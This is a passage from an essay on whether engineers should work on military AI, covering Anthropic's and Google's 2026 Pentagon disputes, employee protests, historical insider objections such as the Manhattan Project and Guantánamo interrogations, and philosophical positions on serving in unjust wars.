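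In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority considered the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude before delivering it. These had more than once stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users. A dispute over Claude's use in a military operation had also left officials unsure whether it would work as they needed. The majority held that this was enough to exclude Anthropic.

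The courts disagreed partly because the two laws are worded differently, and "any person" covers an American supplier more easily than "an adversary" does. The wording doesn't explain why they also disagreed about the government's motive. Lin had the better evidence on motive, since Trump and Hegseth publicly attacked the company's ideology when they announced its punishment. But the appeals court was right that training can affect what a model does on a network its maker can't reach.

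Between the two main rulings, Michael insisted that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" (the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*). On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the department's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably rehear it, since it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). At the start of December, the Washington designation still kept Claude out of the department's supply chain, while the California one had no force.

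### Who should decide how an army uses AI

The government's main argument is that letting a supplier forbid lawful uses is undemocratic, because the supplier is then making policy without having to answer to anyone for it. Voters choose a president, who commands the armed forces, and Congress writes the laws that limit them, but nobody elected Amodei. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

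This argument is stronger than it may look to people who like Anthropic's two limits. Suppose the head of another AI company admires a foreign dictator and forbids the army to use the company's model to defend a country the dictator wants to invade. Most people would want elected officials to make that decision, and they can't object to private vetoes only when they dislike the result.

Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. The practical worry is that an officer facing incoming missiles can't wait for a company to answer the phone. Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief supporting the government, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but argues that a vendor creates uncertainty for the armed forces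 when it keeps control over lawful uses of a system they depend on.

Anthropic agreed that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but claimed the right to decide what it would sell and on what terms. A surgeon who won't perform a certain operation isn't running the hospital, as long as the hospital can hire another. The democratic argument shows that a government may insist on its terms and buy elsewhere if a supplier refuses, but not that every company must accept those terms or that the government may ruin one that doesn't.

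The argument also assumes that the law reflects what voters want. Amodei complained that surveillance law hadn't caught up with what AI can do, and the proper remedy is for Congress to change it. Until Congress acts, an "all lawful uses" clause leaves the executive to interpret old laws. Reliability is a separate issue. Officials may decide how much risk to accept in a weapon, but whoever is in office, a manufacturer that thinks its product will kill the wrong people has good reason not to supply it for weapons.

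The democratic argument does not apply in China. A company there would have at least as much moral reason to refuse to help monitor citizens, but far less chance of winning in court than a company in a democracy.

### What the refusal changed

On the chance of replacement, the older chemist's prediction came true. Another supplier appeared within hours, and eight had signed by May.

Replacement itself took much longer. In June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Michael said that month the department had finished about two-thirds of the move. MeriTalk gave the deadline for removing Anthropic's software as 29 September, seven months after the refusal.

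But the work continued during those months. Anthropic had promised to keep supplying Claude during the handover, and Claude was suggesting targets in Iran the day after Trump ordered agencies to drop it. A delay counts as an effect of refusing only if the work goes undone in the meantime. Stopping at once would have had a larger effect, but it might have endangered both soldiers relying on the system and civilians near their targets.

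For some work, the government doesn't seem to have found a good enough substitute. Even the NSA, which is part of the Department of War, was using Mythos by June. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported in May that the administration was looking for ways to adopt Mythos while defending the designation in court. A supplier is hard to replace if its product is much better than its rivals', but that advantage can disappear with the next release.

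Nobody outside the government can say whether the refusal prevented any mass surveillance or any autonomous attack. There is no public evidence that the department planned to use Claude for either, or that it has since used another company's model that way. If the two limits did block something, OpenAI's model may now be doing it.

The clearest effect was on what the public knows. Before the dispute, few people outside the field had heard of an "all lawful uses" clause. The lawsuits put the emails, the ultimatum and the details of Claude Gov's safeguards on the public record. OpenAI had to explain its terms to a public that had started paying attention. Employees of OpenAI and Google, 149 former judges and a group of Catholic theologians all filed briefs on Anthropic's side.

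Refusing was expensive, though. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. More than a hundred business customers told the company they worried about being associated with it, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a rival model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. Trade groups said their members feared similar treatment. Glover's side effects can therefore run both ways, because a refusal may inspire other companies while the punishment frightens them. The eight agreements in May suggest that fear, or the appeal of the contracts, was the stronger influence at first.

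### One company and one employee

Because Anthropic controlled a product that the military already used, it could propose contract terms, pay lawyers to fight two cases, and make news by publishing a statement. An employee controls only her own labour. If an engineer leaves a team of 50 and her manager takes three months to fill the post, the project loses about 63 working days, which the other 49 members could make up in less than a day and a half. If the work is classified, she can't tell the public why she left.

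An employee's refusal matters more if she has a rare skill and a clearance that a newcomer would wait months for, or if a project needs her signature. A tester who won't certify a model forces her manager to fix the problem or find someone else willing to sign. Staff who refuse together, as some at Google have tried to do, are harder to replace than one person.

A company's refusal also doesn't settle the question for its employees. Anthropic turned down two uses and kept supplying Claude for many others, so an engineer there who objects to targeting tools would have to refuse that work herself. An engineer at OpenAI who shares Amodei's doubts would have to decide whether her company's terms are good enough.

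For most employees, replaceability is a weaker reason to accept a troubling job than it first appears. If the agency can easily find someone just like the applicant, the results are nearly the same whether she accepts or refuses, so what she is willing to do with her own working life can reasonably decide the matter. George's case is harder because his rival is so much worse than he is. An applicant who takes a job to keep out a worse rival needs some evidence that the rival exists and that she would be free to do the work differently.

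## Whether people inside can restrain an institution

An applicant who takes a troubling job because she thinks she would do it better than the next candidate is betting that her managers will let her. Many people who already work for an institution they distrust make a similar bet by staying. They think they can moderate what it does, and they fear that if people like them leave, only people without scruples will remain.

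An employee can restrain an institution from inside only if four conditions hold. She must hear about a decision in time and be able to reach whoever makes it. She needs allies, because a manager can easily move one objector to another project. Her managers must believe that she might leave, and care if she does. The decision must also still be open. Even if each condition is likely, all four together may not be. If she gives each a 60% chance and they are independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.6⁴, or about 13%. They probably aren't fully independent, since someone with powerful allies tends to hear about decisions sooner, so the real figure may be higher.

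### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it ("exit") or try to change it ("voice"). Loyalty, their attachment to the organisation, makes them try voice for longer before they leave.

Exit can weaken voice by removing the people who would have complained loudest. Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad even as they lost business to lorries. The customers who cared most about good service switched first, and the government covered the railways' losses. An agency may likewise fail to improve if its most scrupulous employees resign. But voice is also weak without the possibility of exit, because a manager can safely ignore someone who will never leave.

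Resigning from a government is different from switching to another make of car, because an official who resigns over a war still lives in the country that is fighting it. Staying therefore looks like the responsible choice. Hirschman thought it could look more responsible as the policy got worse, because each official believes that only his presence prevents something even worse.

He drew on James Thomson, who had worked on Asia policy in the Johnson White House during the Vietnam War. Thomson described how senior doubters became the government's official critics. Their colleagues listened politely, felt they had heard the other side, and carried on. He also described an "effectiveness trap", in which officials keep quiet about today's decision to save their influence for a later one.

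### The atomic bomb scientists

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, worked on the atomic bomb because he feared that Germany would build one first. He thought only the threat of retaliation would stop Hitler from using it, and he never meant the Allies to drop theirs, even on Germany. *Leaving the Manhatten Project* (Miller, 2005) quotes the article in which he explained this.

In 1944 Rotblat joined the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, that was designing the atomic bomb. He recalls in *Rotblat Account* that over dinner that March, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. At the time, thousands of Soviets were dying every day fighting Germany. By the end of the year it was clear that the Germans had given up on their own bomb, so Rotblat asked to leave.

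The laboratory's intelligence chief accused Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets, and produced a thick file as evidence. Rotblat easily showed that agents had invented much of it. The chief conceded that the file was worthless but ordered him not to tell anyone why he was leaving. They agreed he would say he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. In Hirschman's terms, this was exit without voice, and it had no visible effect on the bomb.

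Rotblat had known from the start what would end his reason for being there. Many of his colleagues had also joined because of Germany, and he later wondered why they stayed. The reason they gave most often was curiosity about whether the bomb would work, and they thought the debate about using it could wait until after the test. Others wanted to wait until the war with Japan was over. Some agreed with him but feared for their careers. In his view, most scientists were content to let others decide how their work would be used.

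Some scientists in Chicago objected before the bombing. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) asked the government to show the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island before using it in war. They said the United States might then use it against Japan if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum.

Their main argument was that an arms race would follow. Secrecy couldn't protect America for more than a few years, because scientists everywhere knew the basic physics, and owning more bombs wouldn't prevent a surprise attack. Only an international agreement could protect the country, and America would struggle to persuade others to trust it if it had suddenly used such a weapon. Even if no agreement was possible, they thought America should wait to use the bomb, because its rivals would then start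 later and without knowing for sure that one could work. They expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome America's lead, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later.

The report came too late, because the committee advising Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, had recommended on 1 June that the military use the bomb on Japan without warning, ten days before the scientists finished writing, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017). When the physicist James Franck took the report to Washington, an aide falsely told him that Stimson was out of town. Arthur Compton, who oversaw the Chicago laboratory, attached a note complaining that the report ignored the lives the bomb would save. Nobody knows whether Stimson read the report. The government's scientific advisers also disagreed with it, and concluded that no technical demonstration would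 make Japan surrender, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

In July, the physicist Leo Szilard circulated a petition in which he argued that atomic attacks on Japan could not be justified, at least until the Allies had published their terms and given Japan a chance to surrender. Sixty-nine people signed it in Chicago and 67 at the Oak Ridge uranium plant, the Nuclear Museum reports, but neither Stimson nor President Truman saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima.

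The objectors also had little work left to withhold. Chicago's main job had been to develop the reactors that made plutonium, and that was largely finished. Even if every signatory had resigned in July, the United States would probably have dropped the bombs on the same days.

Stimson did change where the atomic bombs fell. Groves wanted to bomb Kyoto, Japan's old capital, and kept putting it back on the list of targets. Stimson kept taking it off and appealed to Truman, warning that destroying the city could make the Japanese so bitter that they would side with the Soviet Union after the war. Truman agreed. Stimson had the authority to intervene, the list was still open, and he gave a reason that mattered to the president. But the planners then added Nagasaki, so sparing Kyoto moved the harm to another city.

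The scientists had more influence after the war, when they could speak in public. They campaigned against a bill that would have given the military a large role in controlling atomic energy, and in 1946 Congress put a civilian commission in charge instead.

### The psychologists' seat at the table

After 2001, American psychologists advised interrogators at Guantánamo Bay and elsewhere, and two of them designed the CIA's coercive interrogation programme. In 2005, a task force of the American Psychological Association (APA), the profession's largest body in the United States, decided that such advice was ethical. It said psychologists could help to keep interrogations safe, legal, ethical and effective. On this view, a psychologist in the room could notice an interrogator becoming cruel and stop him, which is a clear example of the argument for staying inside an institution to restrain it.

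The APA later hired a lawyer, David Hoffman, to investigate. His 2015 report found that the association's ethics director and other officials had secretly worked with Defense Department officials to keep the profession's rules no stricter than the department's own. Most of the task force's voting members worked for the military or intelligence agencies. Hoffman believed the association mainly wanted to please a large employer of psychologists. He found no evidence that its officials knew about the abuse as it was happening, but concluded that they had good reason to suspect it and avoided finding out.

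The APA's ethics code was also weak. From 2002, it let psychologists follow the law or a lawful order that conflicted with their ethical duties, if they had first tried to resolve the conflict. The association had mostly drafted this exception before the attacks of September 2001 and for other reasons. It removed the exception in 2010.

Several people whom Hoffman criticised reject his findings, and some sued for defamation. They say that the department's policies already banned abuse by 2005, so a rule that matched those policies didn't permit any. They also say that he ignored the work of military psychologists who had gone to Guantánamo and Abu Ghraib to reform them. The timing partly supports them. Most of the worst abuse happened before the task force met, so its rules can't have caused it. But even if everyone involved meant well, a professional rule that requires no more than the employer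 does gives a psychologist no grounds for refusing if the employer relaxes its policies.

In 2006, the main American associations of psychiatrists and doctors told their members not to take part directly in interrogations, and the Pentagon said it would prefer to use psychologists. It could easily get around one profession's refusal while another remained willing. In 2015, after Hoffman's report, the psychologists' governing council voted 157 to 1 to ban its members from national security interrogations. The military, which by then had no similar profession left to turn to, sharply cut back psychologists' role at Guantánamo.

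### An order that insiders reversed

One psychologist did help to stop abuse from the inside. In December 2002 Michael Gelles, the chief psychologist of the Naval Criminal Investigative Service, learned from interrogation records at Guantánamo that military interrogators were degrading and threatening a prisoner. He told the service's director, David Brant, whose agents were trying to build criminal cases there. Brant took the problem to Alberto Mora, the navy's top civilian lawyer, and said the service's agents wouldn't take part in abuse even if ordered to.

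Mora found that Donald Rumsfeld, the Secretary of Defense, had personally approved harsh techniques on 2 December. He complained twice to the Pentagon's chief lawyer, and nothing changed. On 15 January 2003, he delivered a draft memo describing the techniques as at best cruel and unusual treatment and at worst torture. He said he would sign it that afternoon unless the order was withdrawn. Rumsfeld suspended his approval the same day.

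Mora didn't need to threaten to resign, because he had advantages that the Chicago scientists lacked. He could walk into the office of a man who saw Rumsfeld daily, and Brant's investigators had given him evidence. Rumsfeld could cancel the order with a phone call. A signed memo would also have put a senior official's warning about torture on record, and anyone who later faced a court or Congress would have had to explain why he ignored it.

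Mora's victory was incomplete. Rumsfeld set up a group of lawyers to review interrogation methods, and in April he approved 24 techniques, some harsher than the army's manual allowed. Nobody told Mora, who believed the group's report had been shelved until after the Abu Ghraib scandal a year later. He also had no authority over the CIA's secret prisons.

### Google in 2018

In September 2017, Google agreed to help the US military analyse drone footage with AI in a programme called Project Maven. Executives said the work was non-offensive and would save lives. More than 4,600 employees signed a petition against it and at least 13 resigned, according to Firstpost's *Google to not renew contract with the US military for Project Maven*. Castelino (2018) reports in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* that the petitioners wrote, "Google should not be in the business of war".

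They won within months. On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would let the contract lapse the following March, according to Bloomberg's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Engadget's *Google reportedly won’t renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018) adds that she said the backlash had been bad for the company. A week later, Google promised not to build AI for weapons but said it would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and search and rescue (AFP, *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons*, 2018).

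The contract was worth only a few million dollars, it had a renewal date, and Google was competing hard for engineers. Google's staff therefore had real power over whether the company renewed it. But they could influence only what Google did. Palantir took over the work, and the system that grew out of it proposed targets in Iran in 2026.

### Google changes its policy

In February 2025, Google removed the promise about weapons from its principles, along with one about surveillance that violates international norms. In *Responsible AI* (2025), it justified the change by arguing that AI had become a general-purpose technology used by countless organisations, that democracies should win the global competition to lead in it, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on national security. Google would now judge each project by whether the benefits "substantially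 outweigh" the likely risks.

In early 2026, the Department of War demanded "any lawful use" terms from Google too. On 27 April, more than 600 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to reject a classified agreement, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Google signed it at 4 p.m. that day, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

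Google's classified AI contract with the Pentagon allows "any lawful government purpose". It advises against using Google's AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without "appropriate" human oversight, which it doesn't define. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal* reports that the government can also ask Google to adjust the model's safety settings. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, said the deal lacked even the contractual guarantee on surveillance that OpenAI seemed to have obtained.

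Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, defended military work in a memo to staff. He wrote that Google had "proudly worked with defense departments" since its earliest days, and agreed that current AI wasn't suitable for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without human oversight (memo summarised in Miller, 2026, *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest*). He also argued that staying engaged with governments "will help democracies benefit from responsible technologies" (The Verge Today, 2026, *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations*).

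That is a reason to sell AI to democratic armies, but it doesn't explain why the limits Walker agreed with are only advice. A better explanation is that Google had seen the government punish Anthropic for insisting on binding limits.

### Alex Turner's campaign

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent months trying to prevent the agreement, a campaign he describes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026). He judged that Google wouldn't much care if 100 ordinary research engineers resigned, but might care if ten stars did, or even one. He also distrusted large coalitions, because Pichai could offer the most senior members huge bonuses to stay, and once a few accepted, the others would lose confidence.

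Turner therefore focused on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Dean and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had both signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner collected about 250 colleagues' signatures on a private petition to Dean and got Dean to sign a court brief supporting Anthropic.

He also used vacation days to write a 25-page proposal for contract terms. The terms would have banned targeting without human control and the untargeted profiling of people, while allowing uses such as missile defence. Dean would have appointed a review body to advise on contracts. Google could have overruled it, but would have had to tell its AI staff in a yearly report. Turner gave Google's sales side two of the body's seven seats and capped delays at ten days to win its support.

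Managers kept telling Turner not to worry, because Google would never sign such a deal. Dean didn't take up the idea of leading the review body. Hassabis passed the proposal to two senior policy staff, who sent Turner to their juniors. The juniors liked it but said an answer would take months. A few weeks later, at 11.45 one night, Turner learned from a group chat that Google had signed. He left on 9 June, according to a shorter account, *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* (Turner, 2026).

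The campaign may have had some effect on the customer. In March, the New York Times reported that Google employees' support for the brief had added to officials' worries that the company might back out, as it had in 2018. Turner had recruited eight of the 18 DeepMind signatories, and Dean as well. But even if the campaign caused a delay of a few weeks, the delay didn't improve the contract.

Turner concludes that "a seat at the table" doesn't work. He asks when the presence of people as senior as Dean and Hassabis would ever matter if they couldn't win a single binding limit on the issue they had publicly pledged themselves to. His evidence that their presence achieved little in this case is strong. His inference from the contract that Dean never threatened to resign is weaker, because Dean may have made a threat that failed.

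Dean did leave Google in August, and Turner credits him with honouring the pledge, although no public evidence shows that he left because of the contract. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) links that month's upheaval at DeepMind, in which Hassabis also stepped down as chief executive, to quite different problems.

Google's insiders did win once that year. In February, the company withdrew from a $100 million contest to build voice control for drone swarms, even though it had advanced. It officially blamed a lack of resources, but The Next Web reports that the decision followed an internal ethics review, according to records seen by Bloomberg. The reviewers could judge a specific weapon before Google had committed itself. The classified agreement gives them far fewer such chances, because the military can put Gemini, Google's main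 model, to new uses without asking the company. Employees who want to influence such work therefore have to do so before the company signs.

### The later resignations

More staff left after the agreement. When Turner wrote his account, he knew of only one other person who had resigned over it, René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher, left in October because Google seemed to have no veto over how the military used its AI and little knowledge of that use. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned the same month.

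*Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Liguori joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing electricity more efficiently. She objected to Google's contracts with both the Israeli and American militaries. She stopped work the day after the company announced the classified agreement, using up her sick leave and holidays. In a farewell letter, she urged her colleagues to "stay human".

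She also spoke to the BBC, although she said her contract forbids her from ever criticising Google. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) quotes the BBC's interviews at length. One employee who stayed predicted that many people committed to DeepMind's original mission could leave and that early-career recruits could replace them. This would resemble what happened to the Nigerian railways. Google told the BBC that it reviews all such contracts for compliance with its principles, has channels for raising concerns, and forbids retaliation.

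These resignations informed the public more than Rotblat's did, because the people who resigned could explain why they left. There is no sign yet that the resignations have changed the contract.

Staff had lost much of their power since 2018. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had made workers easier to ignore, and that Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists where staff once organised. Most of Google's rivals had accepted similar terms. A smaller share of staff also signed the 2026 letter, which eventually gathered about 1,000 names, or roughly 0.5% of the workforce, compared with about 5% for the Maven petition. This may be partly because many staff hadn't heard of the agreement, which Google never announced internally.

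### What AI professionals say about military work

The best-known surveys of AI professionals are out of date, since they came before chatbots, the war in Ukraine and the 2026 contracts. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading conferences. The survey ran in autumn 2019 and had a 17% response rate. Of the respondents, 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but only 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics. Researchers in the United States trusted the American military about half as much as the public did.

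In 2020, a survey of 160 AI professionals by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that about 38% felt positive about working on projects funded by the Department of Defense, nearly 40% were neutral, and less than a quarter felt negative. The biggest attraction was the chance to do cutting-edge research on hard problems, which is similar to the curiosity that kept Rotblat's colleagues at Los Alamos.

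In a newer study, the doctoral thesis *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed decision-makers at AI companies instead of staff. He found that they saw the department as an attractive customer despite its cumbersome contracts. If staff are divided and their bosses are keen to work with the department, protests will be hard to win at most companies.

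In the 2019 survey, 31% of researchers said they would resign or threaten to if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. The handful of known resignations at Google suggests that far fewer would follow through, though the comparison is rough because Google's contract covers much more than weapons and the public record omits threats made in private. Still, an employee counting on her colleagues to resign with her should expect fewer to do so than say they will.

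### Why some objections worked

| Episode | Was the decision open? | What could the objectors use? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franck Report and petition, 1945 | Barely | Argument alone | No effect on the bombing |
| Stimson and Kyoto, 1945 | Yes | His office and access to Truman | Kyoto spared, Nagasaki added |
| Mora's memo, 2003 | Yes, Rumsfeld could cancel the order | A written warning of torture | Order suspended, some methods approved later |
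| Project Maven, 2018 | Yes, renewal was due | Resignations and bad publicity | Google left, Palantir took over |
| Drone contest, 2026 | Yes | An internal ethics review | Google withdrew |
| Classified agreement, 2026 | Briefly | Petitions and a possible resignation by Dean | Google signed |

The successful objectors all opposed a narrow decision and had some way to make going ahead damaging or impossible for the institution. The Franck Report had some of the best arguments, but good arguments weren't enough. Seniority alone wasn't enough either, as Dean and Hassabis found. Most of the victories were partial, because the institution or a rival found another way to do much the same thing.

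These cases can't show how often insiders succeed. People write books about dramatic failures, while an official who gets a clause removed from a contract may never tell anyone.

Voice can work in a dictatorship too. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, asked Nikita Khrushchev in 1961 not to resume nuclear tests, and Khrushchev told him in front of other officials to leave politics to the politicians. In 1962, Sakharov failed to stop a test that he thought was pointless and expected to kill people through fallout. But that year he also suggested a treaty banning all tests except underground ones, which were the hardest to detect. His minister passed the idea on, and the Soviet Union signed such a treaty in 1963. Western governments had already made similar proposals, and the treaty also suited Khrushchev at the time, so nobody can say how much Sakharov contributed.

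### How people overrate their influence

An insider easily mistakes being heard for having influence. Turner's managers reassured him, the juniors praised his proposal, and the head of the laboratory asked for an evaluation, but none of this changed the contract. Thomson described officials who doubted the Vietnam War and had the same experience at a much higher level.

Small victories also look larger to people inside an institution. A tester who gets a warning added to a report will remember that success vividly, but she may never learn whether anyone read the warning, especially if later uses of the report are classified. She also can't see what would have happened without her. If an operation turns out less harmful than she feared, she may credit her own efforts even if her managers never planned anything worse.

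Staying brings rewards such as a salary, interesting problems and the company of friends, which make it tempting to believe that staying does good. Because people adjust gradually, they may also come to accept things they would once have objected to. Waiting to object can be just as harmful. The Los Alamos scientists who decided to wait for peace before speaking up could no longer affect whether the bomb was used in the war.

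The tester can guard against some of this by writing down, before she starts, which decision she expects to influence, by what date, and what would show that she had failed. She might write that she expects her agency to delay at least one model within a year because of her results. If that doesn't happen, she should lower her estimate of her influence, unless every model she tested was safe. She should also show the note to a friend outside the agency, who has less reason than she does to accept a new excuse each year.

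## When the work may be permissible

An engineer who can't count on restraining her agency has to judge a job there by what the agency is likely to do with her work. Philosophers disagree about the standard she should use. Some rule out whole kinds of work whatever the government's aims. Others would let her rely on her government's judgement as long as it has honestly tried to get the answer right.

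### Refusing all weapons research

The philosopher John Forge thinks nobody should design weapons for any state. He starts from the principle that people may harm others only to prevent at least as much harm, and he applies it to anyone who supplies the means of harm. The principle allows some arms production. In Galliott and Forge's *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2021), he accepts that Soviet factories were right to build T-34 tanks to fight the Germans.

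Forge thinks designing a weapon is different, because a design outlives the war that prompted it. Soviet forces used T-34 tanks against an uprising in East Germany in 1953 and a revolution in Hungary in 1956. Nazi death squads in the Soviet Union used a type of rifle that Paul Mauser had designed in 1898. A designer can't foresee every later use, so she can never have good reason to believe they will all be justified. He makes no exception for defence. In *The Morality of Weapons Research*, he denied that any weapon is inherently defensive, and in *The Case Against Weapons Research* (2014), he rejected the usual appeal to defence and deterrence.

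Jai Galliott, who has worked on these questions for armed forces, replies that if careful designers withdraw, less reputable ones will take over. A careful designer could build a weapon that recognises a Red Cross symbol and aborts the strike. He also points out that cars kill people, yet nobody thinks it wrong to design them. Forge answers that weapons are made to kill, whereas a terrorist who drives a lorry into a crowd is misusing the lorry. He adds that people aren't to blame for harm they merely fail to prevent.

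Forge's answer about cars is good, but his conclusion is stricter than his principle. A weapon could prevent more harm than it causes even if some of its users were murderers. He can fairly say that nobody could estimate that balance for a rifle made in at least ten countries. It is easier to estimate for a software exploit, which usually stops working once the manufacturer fixes the flaw. His view also disadvantages the victims of aggression. If every scrupulous engineer in an invaded country followed it, the country would have to fight with old designs while the invader's engineers kept developing new ones.

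The argument is strongest against someone who builds a targeting tool. It doesn't obviously apply to someone who measures what a model can do, though it would if she started writing new attacks for her state's hackers.

### Serving only just causes

In an essay for the Boston Review, McMahan argued that, contrary to the traditional view, soldiers can do wrong by fighting in an unjust war even if they keep to the rules. A rampaging murderer who kills a police officer as she tries to shoot him can't plead self-defence, even though she was threatening his life. Similarly, German soldiers had no right to kill Poles defending Poland. Someone who enlists therefore risks "becoming an instrument of injustice", because he promises to fight before he knows whom he will fight or why.

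The risk of fighting unjustly depends on the state, and McMahan thinks it is higher in the Sudanese army than in the Swedish one. But he suspects that most soldiers in history have fought unjustly. He argues that both sides in a war can have wholly unjust aims but can't both have wholly just ones, so unjust sides have probably outnumbered just ones. Most soldiers nevertheless believed their war was just.

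The sixteenth-century Spanish philosopher Francisco de Vitoria thought a subject who was unsure whether a war was just should obey, because refusal might hand his country to its enemies. McMahan draws the opposite conclusion in *Collectivist Defenses of the Moral Equality of Combatants*. One person's refusal will hardly ever lose a war, and killing innocent people by fighting in an unjust war is usually worse than failing to protect innocent people by refusing to fight in a just one.

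Suppose someone deciding whether to fight considers wrongly killing a person three times as bad as failing to save one, and would kill as many people in an unjust war as he would save in a just one. If q is the chance that the war is unjust, fighting is the smaller moral risk only when 3q is less than 1 − q, so he should be more than 75% confident that the war is just. With equal weights, the threshold would be 50%. The example uses invented numbers, but it illustrates why McMahan requires more than an even chance that the war is just.

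A respondent in the Boston Review complained that McMahan would replace the judgement of a democratic government with that of armed individuals. McMahan (2013), in *The Moral Responsibility of Volunteer Soldiers*, answered by imagining a group of stateless people who have no right to kill the citizens of a nearby country. They set up a democracy, elect representatives, and go to war against that country without a just cause. He said it would be "moral alchemy" if voting among themselves gave them permission to kill outsiders.

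Seth Lazar objected that people may serve in an army if the good it does can reasonably be expected to outweigh its wrongs and nothing else could do its job. McMahan asked who benefits, since the security that a strong army gives an aggressor doesn't compensate the aggressor's victims. If an army benefits humanity as a whole, that might justify joining it, but not fighting in a particular unjust war.

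As a remedy, he proposes giving serving soldiers a legal right to refuse to fight in particular wars. American soldiers must already disobey manifestly unlawful orders. He admits that some people would abuse the right, and that it could hinder wars to rescue foreigners from massacre. But he expects more soldiers to refuse unjust wars than just ones, because the evidence against unjust wars is usually stronger. That seems plausible, although a government with a bad case also has more reason to hide the evidence.

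Most civilian AI workers can already exercise part of this right by resigning. But unlike soldiers, they rarely know which war their work will serve. A model that an engineer tests in peacetime could help repel or start an invasion two years later.

### Trusting an honest process

David Estlund, a political philosopher at Brown University, thinks a good decision process can make it right to carry out an unjust decision. His paper *On Following Orders in an Unjust War* describes a man who has embezzled $1,000 and received a 20-year sentence after a fair trial. His jailer knows that anything over five years is indefensible and could easily let him escape. Estlund believes most people would say the jailer may keep him locked up, and he thinks the jailer also has a duty to. Courts make mistakes, but a jailer who released everyone he thought had served long enough would put his own verdict above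 theirs.

He argues that soldiers are in the same position if their government has made an honest and competent effort to fight only just wars. He calls this the "honest mistake standard". Even a fair vote would not meet it if the vote merely counted what people wanted, because the process has to include open argument about whether the war is just. Orders also lose their authority if they are "not even close" to what justice would allow. A soldier might have to obey an order to give prisoners two meals a day instead of the three they are due, but not an order to torture them.

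Estlund applied this to the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Assuming that American politics met his standard, a soldier who had good reason to think that Iraq was no threat should still have fought if the government's contrary belief was not too unreasonable. If officials were lying, he might have been free to refuse, or even obliged to.

Estlund (2025), in *The Weight of Authority in War*, sets out five conditions that favour obedience:

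- The government has tried in good faith to avoid fighting unjustly.
- It has considered any important evidence the soldier has.
- The government and the soldier believe that the enemy is in the wrong and poses a great threat, and the government has good grounds for this.
- Only killing enemy soldiers can remove the threat.
- The killing would be permissible if the government's beliefs were true.

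He concedes that a severe enough wrong can still cancel a government's authority, and gives the example of an order that would contribute to the collapse of civilisation. This exception matters to people who fear advanced AI, because it could cover an order to release a model they believe might cause a catastrophe.

The comparison with the jailer is weakest for foreigners. The courts that convicted the embezzler have also protected him. A foreign soldier who dies in a mistaken war had nobody to represent him in the debate that led to it, and he got nothing from the institutions that held that debate. Estlund can reply that a state can't defend anybody if its soldiers insist on being convinced before they fight. That is a good reason to accept orders in close cases, but it doesn't explain why the foreigner should suffer for the state's mistakes.

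This argument applies poorly to secret AI programmes, because Estlund's warning signs include restricted public debate, official deception, and too much power in the hands of people eager for war. He also accepts that a jailer may resign with due notice, so even someone who would have a duty to obey an agency while working there has no duty to apply.

### Spying to prevent serious violations of rights

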